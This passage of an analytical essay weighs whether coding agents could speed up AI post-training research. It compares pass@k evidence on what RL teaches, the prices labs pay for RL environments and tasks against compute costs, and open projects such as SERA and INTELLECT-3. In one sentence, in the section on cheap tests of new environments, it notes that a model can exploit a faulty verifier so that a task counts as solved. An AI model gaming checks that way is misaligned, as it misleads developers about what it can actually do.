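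The experiment probably understates the value of better designs at the frontier. Many of them are meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which brings no benefit in a small run. Filtering the data may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. The tests were also easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and different data might work better for harder coding tests.

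A rival explanation is that a few designs give larger efficiency gains as training compute grows. In experiments Epoch AI describes, a transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older kind of network at one level of compute and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Fast growth in compute could then produce gains that appear to come from many new ideas. But these experiments were tiny, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter, but that better data more likely explains the latest gains, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

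Even if Millidge is right, his thesis only partly supports premise 1, because much of the better data he describes went into pretraining, as did all the data in the experiment. The thesis also widens the range of work that coding agents might speed up. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could find many data improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. But those comparisons take compute, so this route fits premise 3 less well.

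### Does RL teach new abilities?

Premise 1 also depends on how long post-training can keep producing gains. If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, the base model limits those gains. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1, it measures how reliably the model solves problems, and with a large k, it measures the share it can solve at all.

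Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version on one set of math problems. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it solved in another set, and for 24 of those problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

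Later work supports this view for short problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school math problems that a model got right only after RL, and found that the base model solved every one within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matched the results of RL without further training, using extra compute to choose answers to which the base model already assigned high probability.

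Other researchers dispute what the falling pass@k scores mean. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has learned anything new. In its experiments, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL, while others that had been solvable could no longer be solved. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes two stages, in which early training favors solutions that are already likely and longer training encourages exploration. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights never fully solved any of a family of artificial puzzles in 128 attempts, but it solved them all after RL in stages.

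Yue and colleagues suggested that tasks with many steps might give a different result, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to answer questions by searching a set of paragraphs. Some questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, need a second search that depends on the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the model solved five after RL that it hadn't solved before, and failed one that it had. The researchers call this a substantial expansion, but chance could explain much of it. On mathematics, a control that the training didn't cover, the model gained three problems and lost three.

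In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent advantage for trained models on four interactive benchmarks, as long as the agents could take enough steps. But the trained model's individual decisions were no better on average. In identical situations on a coding benchmark, it chose the better action 47% of the time. After the researchers inserted a mistake, that rose to 67%, and the trained model finished the task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

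For long tasks, reliability is hard to separate from ability. Suppose a task has 50 stages and a model has an 80% chance of getting through each one, including recovering from any mistakes. It will finish about one attempt in 70,000, so in practice it can't do the task. At 97% per stage, it will finish more than one in five. RL can therefore enable a model to complete whole tasks without teaching it any step that the base model never takes.

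If RL only draws out existing abilities, premise 1 can still be true of the past two years, because users need a model that succeeds on the first attempt. The gap of more than 40 points in Yue and colleagues' comparison also leaves plenty of room for improvement. But the gains from each base model would eventually run out, and building environments faster would use them up sooner. Further progress would then require new pretraining.

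If RL can teach new abilities, better tasks could keep a model improving for longer, although pretraining would still matter. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, RL transferred skills to a new setting only if that setting had made up about 1% or more of the pretraining data. A model learns most from tasks it can only sometimes solve, so progress would depend on a steady supply of harder ones. Building environments faster is most likely to matter in this case.

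## What environments and tasks cost in labor and in compute

The argument's second premise is that human labor on environments, verifiers, evaluation harnesses and data is the main input to post-training research. Labs buy much of this work from outside companies, so we can compare its price with the cost of the compute used to train on it.

### What laboratories pay

The most detailed prices come from interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. They interviewed nine people by call and nine in writing, from companies that build environments, frontier laboratories, and younger companies that train their own models. The figures are anonymous recollections and were not taken from invoices, but sellers and buyers gave similar ones.

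Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software engineering task can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. The environment is a separate expense. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each, while a $20,000 website copy spread over 200 tasks adds $100. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of the simpler copies and reuses them for later models. At $20,000 each, even 500 copies would cost only $10 million.

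Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task or environment. The premium compensates the seller for giving up other customers and doesn't pay for extra labor. Prices can also be lower than the cost of the work, because competition pushes them down and the sellers' investors absorb some of the cost. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees, and think that Anthropic deliberately buys from more than a dozen.

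Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research equates $100 with about an hour of a decent software engineer's time, so a task in the usual price range contains two to 20 hours of work. Other experts cost more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour to attorneys. Mercor, which hires such experts on behalf of laboratories, pays them about two thirds of its revenue. If a $2,000 legal task had the same split, it would pay for a little over three hours of a lawyer's time at that rate. But builders often make many similar environments at once, as Greenblatt notes, so a batch can contain weeks of work even when each task is cheap.

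Laboratories also do more of this work themselves than they used to. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" to Barber and Denain. A laboratory that builds its own tasks avoids paying the seller's margin, keeps its training plans secret and can use its own staff's expertise, for example in AI research. OpenAI is setting up an in-house human data team, according to Kourabi and Patel. The team's cost will appear as salaries rather than as payments to sellers, so sellers' revenue increasingly understates what laboratories spend on tasks.

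### What it costs to train on a task

Mechanize, which profits if laboratories pay more for environments, estimated the cost of the computing in August 2025. Its calculation has four steps:

| Step | Assumption | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one attempt | 500,000 tokens | – |
| Price of computing | $15 per million tokens | $7.50 per attempt |
| Attempts per training run | 64 | $480 per run |
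| Training runs that use the task | 5 | $2,400 in total |

Mechanize forecast this length by extrapolating one year ahead. In its experience, attempts at frontier tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had found lengths growing fivefold a year. Attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of real software problems, average about 20,000. At 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives $96 a run and $480 over five runs, which explains why Mechanize thought it inefficient in 2025 to spend much less than $500 on a task. A lab's average will be lower if it also trains on many short problems.

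Barber and Denain's interviewees also mentioned 64 attempts, but Mehta and colleagues used eight, which would reduce the total to $300. The calculation assumes that the model practices each task only once per run, but some runs go through their tasks several times, which would raise the total.

Mechanize calls five runs a conservative figure, because laboratories reuse tasks in research as well as in training their main models. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories buy environments once and keep them, which supports this. But a laboratory may retire a task before the fifth run, once the model always passes it. Research runs may also use smaller models, which cost less per token.

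The price, which was what xAI charged customers for text written by its model Grok 4, matters most. Mechanize treats it as an opportunity cost, because a chip used for practice attempts could have earned that much from customers. This holds only if customers would have bought the extra tokens at that price, so a laboratory with spare chips gives up much less by training on them. Anthropic's customers probably would have bought the extra tokens in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

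The price charged to customers can also be far above the cost of the computing. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85% a year later. xAI's margin on Grok 4 isn't publicly known, but the computing for Mechanize's task would cost about $2,100 over five runs at Anthropic's earlier margin and about $350 at its later one.

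The estimate also has two smaller errors, which partly offset each other. It overstates the cost of the text that the model reads in an agent's transcript, such as error messages, because AI companies usually charge less for that than for text the model writes. It also leaves out the computing needed to update the weights and run the containers, which makes it too low. Kourabi and Patel describe RL as mostly inference, which here means generating attempts, so including that computing probably wouldn't change the order of magnitude.

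Greenblatt made a rougher estimate for a hard software engineering task. He assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's estimate has 64 attempts in each of five runs, or 320 in total. That is well within Greenblatt's range for the number of attempts, so the two estimates differ because of the cost per attempt. At Anthropic's 2026 margin, the compute for Mechanize's $7.50 attempt would cost about $1.10, close to the top of Greenblatt's $0.10 to $1 range.

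The compute for training on one task therefore costs between $10 and $2,400, while the task itself usually sells for $200 to $2,000. Unless Mechanize's highest figure is typical, a lab that buys a task pays at least as much for the work of making it as for training on it. This is the strongest price evidence for premise 2, but it covers only training on finished tasks, and post-training researchers also use compute for experiments on methods.

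### Does costly compute justify costly tasks?

Mechanize's claim that cheap tasks waste compute rests on this estimate. A vague prompt or faulty verifier spoils every attempt at the task, so Mechanize treats task quality and compute as complements. If the attempts cost $2,400, saving a few hundred dollars on creating the task makes little sense. Mechanize expected spending per task to rise in proportion to compute per task. Laboratories would then rely less on programs that generate many variants of a task and on low-paid contractors, and more on full-time specialists who spend months building knowledge of a field.

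The conclusion depends on how much more a model learns from a better task, which Mechanize doesn't measure. Suppose a laboratory can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $2,000, and the compute costs $2,400 either way. The totals are $2,500 and $4,400, so the cheap task is the better buy if the model learns more than 57% as much from it as from the expensive one. If the compute costs only $240, the totals are $340 and $2,240, and the threshold falls to 15%. Complementarity can hold in both cases. Overestimating the cost of compute, for example by using a price with a large profit margin, can therefore make the expensive task look like the better buy when it isn't.

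Laboratories also need a great many tasks. Mechanize's founders wrote about quantity in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), before the company made its case for quality. They calculated that DeepSeek-R1 had learned from about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. Using as much compute for RL as for pretraining would require tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years of nonstop work, or about 88 million hours. That is equivalent to 11 million tasks that each take a person a working day. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost $2.2 billion to $22 billion.

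This figure is very rough, since more attempts per task would reduce the number of tasks needed. But at that scale, no laboratory could ignore the price of a task. The essay's solution was to have models recreate existing software, because the original program shows the correct behavior. People would still have to do substantial engineering work on the tests.

Mechanize forecast that tasks for flagship models would cost a few thousand dollars each within about a year, by August 2026. Five months into that period, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices below $2,000. Those prices include what smaller buyers paid, so the largest laboratories may have been paying more for their flagship models. Exclusive rights could also raise prices to the forecast level without any increase in labor, since a task that costs $500 on ordinary terms would cost $2,000 to $2,500 if sold exclusively.

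There is also little sign of the predicted move away from automatically produced tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, and Kourabi and Patel expect the leading laboratories to combine such extraction with programs that insert bugs into working code. They also believe that laboratories have bought defunct startups to use their private code as raw material for these pipelines. The forecast looks too high for the typical task, though not for the hardest ones. Rates of $400 an hour for lawyers are consistent with laboratories wanting more expert work, but they don't show how many hours go into each task.

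### Company totals

Labor looks much less important in yearly totals. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion or more that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments in a year with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The first number is about 5% of the second. They conclude that compute spending is far larger, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

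That conclusion is probably right, but the 5% figure means little. It is one company's possible spending divided by another's projected spending, and the $19 billion includes pretraining and all other research.

Based on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $12 billion in a year, and its planned $1 billion for environments would be about a twelfth of that. This still compares planned spending with actual spending, and the $12 billion includes pretraining.

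Anthropic may also have spent much less than it discussed. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with companies focused on coding and computer-use environments, and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would be only $450 million. But the estimate leaves out other kinds of environments and anything Anthropic builds itself, so both it and the larger amount Anthropic discussed could be right.

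Greenblatt also estimated a billion dollars. He thought a large AI company could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments, which for OpenAI would easily come to that much. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Five percent of the total would be about $630 million, which is between Wing VC's range and the reported plan.

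Later figures cover all human data, including work by experts who write model answers or grade a model's output. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from AI developers, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. By June, Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. Kourabi and Patel believed in January that its larger competitor, Surge, had revenue close to $1 billion a year. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

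None of these figures shows how much went to environments. Mercor moved further into that business only recently, when it bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). But premise 2 also covers data and verifiers, so the broader category of human data is more relevant to it. Human data is clearly a business worth billions of dollars a year and growing fast, but it is still small next to compute. Mercor earned roughly $560 million from all model developers in the first half of 2026, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute for training, research and internal use.

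Part of what laboratories pay for human data already goes to running AI models. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). That comparison probably excludes payments to contractors, which are Mercor's largest cost.

### What a small share of spending can show

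A laboratory's RL training depends completely on suitable tasks, even if they make up a small share of its budget. Without them, the laboratory could spend billions on RL compute and leave the model's weights unchanged.

But the argument depends on how much progress a little more of each input would add. Spending shares measure this only if a laboratory can buy as much of both inputs as it wants and divides its budget well. If both hold, and spending on environments is a twelfth of spending on compute, 1% more work on environments would add about a twelfth as much progress as 1% more compute. Taken at face value, this counts heavily against premise 2 for AI research as a whole. For post-training alone, the share would be larger because compute spending would exclude pretraining.

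Laboratories can't buy as much as they want, though. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Customers would apparently have bought more tasks at the going price, so spending understates what additional tasks are worth to them. The same is true of compute if Anthropic is as short of it as its filing states. Both shares of spending are then distorted, and the data can't show which shortage is worse.

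The accounts also omit some of the labor that goes into tasks. When a laboratory extracts coding tasks from GitHub, it pays almost nothing for the tests, because the original programmers wrote them for their own projects. A laboratory that bought a copy of a website in 2025 can train its next model on it without paying for it again, but it must pay for computing with every run. A year's spending on environments can therefore be small even if the people who built them over many years contributed a great deal to the model.

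## How much compute post-training research needs

Training a model on one finished task costs between $10 and $2,400 in compute. Researchers also use compute to decide what to train on and how. Premise 3 is that this research takes less compute than pretraining research. Writing an environment takes almost none, because a person or a coding agent needs little more than a machine that can run the software. Testing whether the environment improves a large model can take far more, because the most direct test is to train the model on it.

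### Where the compute goes

Rollouts usually take the largest share of compute. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for each one, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Updating the weights is faster per token because the system can process a whole finished attempt at once. The system also generates many attempts that teach the model nothing, such as those in groups that all pass or all fail.

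Long agent tasks need more compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that math examples in the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens. Mechanize estimated that an attempt at a frontier agent task takes about 100,000 tokens, some of which the model reads rather than writes. At those lengths, 64 attempts take about 390,000 tokens for a math problem and 6.4 million for an agent task, yet each attempt still produces only one score. Some computer-use tasks also last several hours, according to Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and hardware can sit idle until the slowest attempts finish.

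Simulators mostly run on ordinary servers without GPUs, so they add less to the cost, but a slow one leaves the GPUs idle. Verifiers vary more in how much compute they need. Unit tests need little, while a large language model used as a grader can need as much hardware as the model in training. *DeepTrans* (2025), which trained a translation model, used 16 GPUs for RL, eight of them for the grader.

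Researchers also use compute to choose tasks and settings. One RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 questions, but Patel and AJ argue that finding questions of the right difficulty took substantial compute. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of Olmo 3's post-training several times to find good settings for their base model, because there is little theory to predict them. Testing the intermediate versions took a larger share of compute than it had in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

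### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek's papers give figures for three models, and xAI has described its RL compute for Grok 4 in general terms.

| Model | Post-training compute | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | over ten times xAI's previous RL compute | "at pretraining scale" |
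| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | no figure in hours | over 10% |

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prices it at $2, which makes the total for R1 about $294,000. About 101,000 of the hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by RL without fine-tuning it first. Another 41,000 went to R1 itself and 5,000 to creating fine-tuning data. The total leaves out an earlier pilot on a model with 30 billion weights, compared with about 660 billion for R1. R1 started from V3's base model, so its percentage in the table is calculated using V3's 2.66 million hours of pretraining.

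*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports post-training compute only as a share of pretraining compute. If pretraining used about as much as V3's, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for R1. DeepSeek reports that performance kept improving as it extended the RL budget, and it expects more compute to help further. It also names too little post-training compute as one of three main weaknesses of open models. This suggests that more compute was still valuable to DeepSeek, but the company also added thousands of new tasks, and its results don't separate the two effects.

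xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement, describes RL on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs "at pretraining scale". The phrase could refer to the number of chips or to the total compute, and xAI gives no GPU-hours that would settle it. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company's statement that RL for Grok 4 took ten times as much compute as RL for Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed ten times as much RL compute as any rival model, but rivals don't publish the figures needed to check this.

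Post-training budgets therefore grew quickly from a very low base. But these figures mostly describe the training of released models and don't show how much compute developers used on experiments beforehand.

### What short runs can predict

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL methods, mostly on math problems and a model with eight billion weights. That is 2.7 times the total for R1, on newer chips.

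They wanted to predict the result of a long training run from its early part. During training, they regularly measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. They then fitted this S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the researchers' final method, training reaches 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Beyond that, more compute adds little unless researchers raise the ceiling.

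In the first experiments, two newer formulas for the weight update raised the ceiling by a large margin. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the programs that generate attempts and update weights then computed more similar token probabilities. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached it. For example, generating attempts continuously, without waiting for a whole batch to finish, reduced idle time. The method of scaling the advantages made little difference.

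The researchers combined the best choices in a method called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached a similar performance ceiling, though at different speeds, so a change may matter much less in a good method than in a weak one.

The curves predicted longer runs well. A fit to the first 8,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 16,000, and a fit to the first 50,000 matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 matched the results up to 45,000. But these forecasts only reach two to three times the length of the fitted run, on the same model, so a laboratory still has to complete a third to a half of the long run. Very short runs are less useful. The fits usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and some methods that looked better early on, such as smaller batches, fell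 behind later.

Forecasts may also be less reliable for the tasks that matter most to coding agents. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extending such curves to as much as twice the compute gave highly reliable predictions in mathematics but more variable ones in coding and planning, where training was noisier. The curve also tends to flatten only late in training, a point most runs with limited compute don't reach, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from those runs.

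A more basic limit for someone who builds environments is that Khatri and colleagues define the formula for a fixed model and fixed training data, and a new environment changes the data. Their curves show how well a model learns one kind of task, but a laboratory also wants to know whether learning it helps with other work. In the runs with smaller batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early even though the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

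### Cheap tests of a new environment

The test that uses the least compute is to have an existing model attempt the tasks without any training. DeepSeek had a model attempt each of its automatically generated agent tasks 100 times and kept only those it solved at least once, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. It also tested several models on 50 of the tasks. An earlier version of its own model solved 12%, and the best competing model solved 62%, so the tasks were hard but possible.

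These tests need only rollouts, and a laboratory can run them when customer demand is low. Patel and AJ know of at least one laboratory that uses idle chips to generate training data. But 100 attempts at each of 4,417 tasks is about 440,000 attempts, which would cost $44,000 to $440,000 at the $0.10 to $1 per attempt that Ryan Greenblatt assumed.

Pass rates identify tasks the model currently can't learn from, but they poorly predict how much it will learn from the rest. Jiaxin Zhang's review of the field, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026), gives the example of SWE-smith, a project that creates coding tasks by inserting bugs into working software. SWE-smith's difficulty ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task but not how much the task helped in training. Pass rates also count a task as solved when the model has only exploited a faulty verifier.

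A better test is to train a small model on the new tasks. The table compares the cost of such a run with the cost of larger ones. It uses DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour for every run, although the ScaleRL runs used newer chips that probably cost more to rent.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| *Context-Aware RL*, 7 to 8 billion weights | 240–288 | $480–$580 |
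| ScaleRL, first comparisons, 8 billion weights | 3,500–4,000 | $7,000–$8,000 |
| ScaleRL, one choice undone, 8 billion weights | 16,000 | $32,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RL only, 660 billion weights | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| ScaleRL, longest run, 8 billion weights | 100,000 | $200,000 |

The first row comes from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026). Each run took about three days on four GPUs, and each variation tested required another run that used a similar amount of compute.

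Suppose a laboratory buys 100 tasks at $1,000 each and compares a run that includes them with one that doesn't. On the small model, the two runs together cost about $1,150, or roughly 1% of the price of the tasks. At the scale of R1, they cost $164,000, which is more than the tasks. People's work is therefore by far the larger cost of developing environments if the comparison on the small model is enough to show whether the tasks help, but compute is the larger cost if only the large model can show this.

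Experiments on small models can mislead researchers in several ways. Tasks that a frontier model passes 3% of the time may be impossible for a small one, which then learns nothing from them. Jiaxin Zhang also describes Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks. RL on its tasks barely improved a small model that had not first learned from examples how to use the agent's tools, so a laboratory could wrongly blame the environment. Results from small models also don't always carry over to larger ones. In ScaleRL, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model but clearly helped the larger one, Scout.

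A small model can also make an environment look better than it is. With Endless Terminals, scores rose strongly on tasks like those in training but stayed low on a benchmark written by people, unless the model had first learned from examples. To test whether gains transfer to other tasks, DeepSeek ran RL on its own large model using only the generated agent tasks, then compared the result with the model before that training. A laboratory could also test tasks from one field at a time on specialist models, like those DeepSeek trains in areas such as mathematics and agentic coding before distilling them into the final model, but each specialist takes a large RL run.

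Even a test at full scale may miss a small improvement. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the same ScaleRL run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02, so one pair of runs can't reliably detect a batch of tasks that raises the ceiling by 0.01. Testing hundreds of environments together makes the effect larger and uses less compute per environment, but it shows only whether the whole batch helped. If coding agents produced ten times as many environments, a laboratory would need more runs or would know less about each one.

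### How post-training compares with pretraining

Premise 3 clearly holds for DeepSeek's full-size runs. V3's pretraining took 65 times as much GPU time as R1's RL. Post-training experiments can start from a finished base model, so researchers can try many sets of tasks without repeating pretraining.

But pretraining researchers also test most ideas on small models rather than in full-size runs. Khatri and colleagues note that pretraining has well-established methods for predicting how larger runs will perform, while RL was only beginning to develop them. A pretraining researcher may therefore learn more from a small experiment than someone testing an environment would. None of these sources compares the compute needed to evaluate a typical idea in each field, which is what premise 3 is about.

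Better-designed tasks and grading can reduce the compute that training needs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training an online research agent with more detailed and better structured grading criteria. The agent reached competitive performance for about $1,700, while an earlier agent, DR Tulu, cost over $30,000. Its RL took 140 steps instead of 1,900 and used about a thirteenth of the GPU-hours. The systems differ in other ways too, so the criteria may not explain the whole saving. xAI credits new infrastructure and algorithms with making Grok 4's training six times as compute-efficient. If coding agents can do more of this kind of work, they could reduce the compute that experiments need as well as build environments faster.

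Larger RL runs would increase the compute that post-training research needs. Barnett and colleagues expected laboratories to scale RL up to the compute used for frontier pretraining, about a thousand times what they estimated for R1. A full-scale trial of a new set of environments would then take as much compute as pretraining a frontier model, so laboratories would have to judge most environments by smaller tests.

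## What small teams and open projects achieved with little compute

If post-training research needs little compute, small teams should be able to do it well. Outsiders can check this by looking at open projects, which publish their methods, data and often costs. The table shows three projects that started from models other companies had pretrained. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, and AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

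| Project | Authors | Starting model | Training | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent (2025) | 15 | Qwen 3-32B | RL on coding tasks | about 26 times SERA's for the same score | 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified |
| SERA-32B (2026) | 5 | Qwen 3-32B | imitation of GLM-4.6 | 960 GPU-hours ($2,000) to beat earlier open projects | 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | 22 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | imitation of DeepSeek-R1, then RL | up to 740,000 GPU-hours | 88.0% on AIME 2025 |

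Open projects can still use a lot of compute. If INTELLECT-3's 512 GPUs ran nonstop for 60 days, it used five times the total GPU time DeepSeek reported for R1. SERA used less than 1% of R1's total, but it did so by avoiding RL altogether.

### A coding agent for $2,000

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) set out to train a coding agent with 32 GPUs. They judged RL too difficult for a group of their size because it requires containers to run code in, software to coordinate many machines, and a lot of tuning. Instead, they fine-tuned a finished model on a stronger model's attempts. The paper lists a team of one researcher, two engineers and two advisors, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) credits a single researcher with most of the work.

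The method generates its own tasks. The stronger model, called the teacher, receives a software project and a vague prompt saying that a randomly chosen function has one of 51 kinds of problem. It explores the code, changes something, and writes up the change as a pull request. Then it starts again with only that description and tries to make the same change. A program counts how many lines of the first change reappear in the second. The method needs no unit tests, so it works on any repository.

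Even the comparison turned out to be unnecessary with training sets of up to 7,400 attempts, since models learned as much from unfiltered attempts as from those that reproduced the whole change. Shen and colleagues suggest that a wrong attempt can still demonstrate useful skills, such as turning an instruction into an edit. Skipping the comparison wouldn't work in RL, where the verifier's score determines which behavior training reinforces.

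The starting model solved 24.4% of the benchmark's problems and SERA-32B solved 49.5%, a gain of 25 points. SERA's new way of making tasks accounts for only a small part of that gain. With the same teacher and 4,776 examples each, SERA's method reached 30.0%, and the older SWE-smith method, which inserts bugs and runs tests, reached 25.3%. SERA's method did slightly worse than data from another project, BugPilot, with about a tenth fewer examples. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from imitating a good teacher on many examples. The team preferred open models as teachers partly because closed models often don't show their full reasoning, which is needed to train the student.

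Shen and colleagues put the cost at $2,000 to beat earlier open projects and $9,000 to match Devstral-Small-2, a strong coding model with public weights but unreleased training data. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* gives a wider range, with $400 enough to match earlier open results and $12,000 to match leading industry models of similar size.

Specializing a model in one codebase is cheaper still. For about $1,300, the team trained a model on 8,000 attempts at problems in Django, a framework for building websites. It solved 52.2% of the benchmark's Django problems, compared with 51.2% for the teacher model it imitated, which is well within the margin of error. A company could use this method to get a cheap model specialized in its own code. The method is less useful to a laboratory that already has the strongest model, because there is no better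 teacher to imitate. Shen and colleagues write that RL may be the only way to make further progress at the frontier.

### Two months on 512 GPUs

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project at the company Prime Intellect. The team took a base model with 106 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, fine-tuned it in two stages, and then trained it by RL. The fine-tuning, RL and side experiments all ran on one cluster over two months.

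The team took most of its tasks from public collections. Its 21,200 math problems came from four collections, including one from DAPO, an open project on RL methods. It also used 29,300 science problems, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 coding problems, as well as tasks in web research and software repair.

People still had to make those tasks usable. The program that checked math answers rejected a noticeable share of correct ones, so the team had a second model recheck every answer marked wrong. The team rated each math problem's difficulty by having a small model with four billion weights attempt it eight times. It also tested its web research environment by training a model of that size on it for 122 steps of RL. Scores rose, which showed that the environment worked, and the test used a tiny fraction of the compute of a full run. Premise 3 depends on small tests like this, although this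 one could not show how much the environment would help the large model.

Much of the remaining work was ordinary software engineering. Coding tasks needed more than 4,000 containers running at once, and at that scale the standard software took up to 2.5 seconds to pass on each command, so the engineers wrote a replacement that sends commands directly to the containers. They also reduced idle time with software that updates the model's weights while the model is still generating attempts. Without this, each training step took more than twice as long.

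The published settings imply a cost of roughly 10 cents per attempt, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Each step used 480 GPUs for about 1,500 seconds, or 200 GPU-hours, so it cost about $400 and covered 4,096 attempts. Without the software for updating weights during generation, each attempt would have cost more than 20 cents, so programming saved a large amount of compute. If coding agents can do such work, they make experiments cheaper as well as environments. Patel and AJ write that setting up RL well takes a significantly larger engineering team than pretraining does, so there may be a lot of this work.

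INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.3% on a test of short programming problems. Z.ai's own model, trained from the same base, scored 82.0% and 61.5%. Because the pretraining was the same, the differences must come from later training. For INTELLECT-3, the first stage of that training alone included about six million fine-tuning examples, many with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so the final scores reflect both this imitation and RL. Scores generally rose during RL, so it did contribute, and they hadn't leveled off when the run ended.

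### Pretraining and teachers that others paid for

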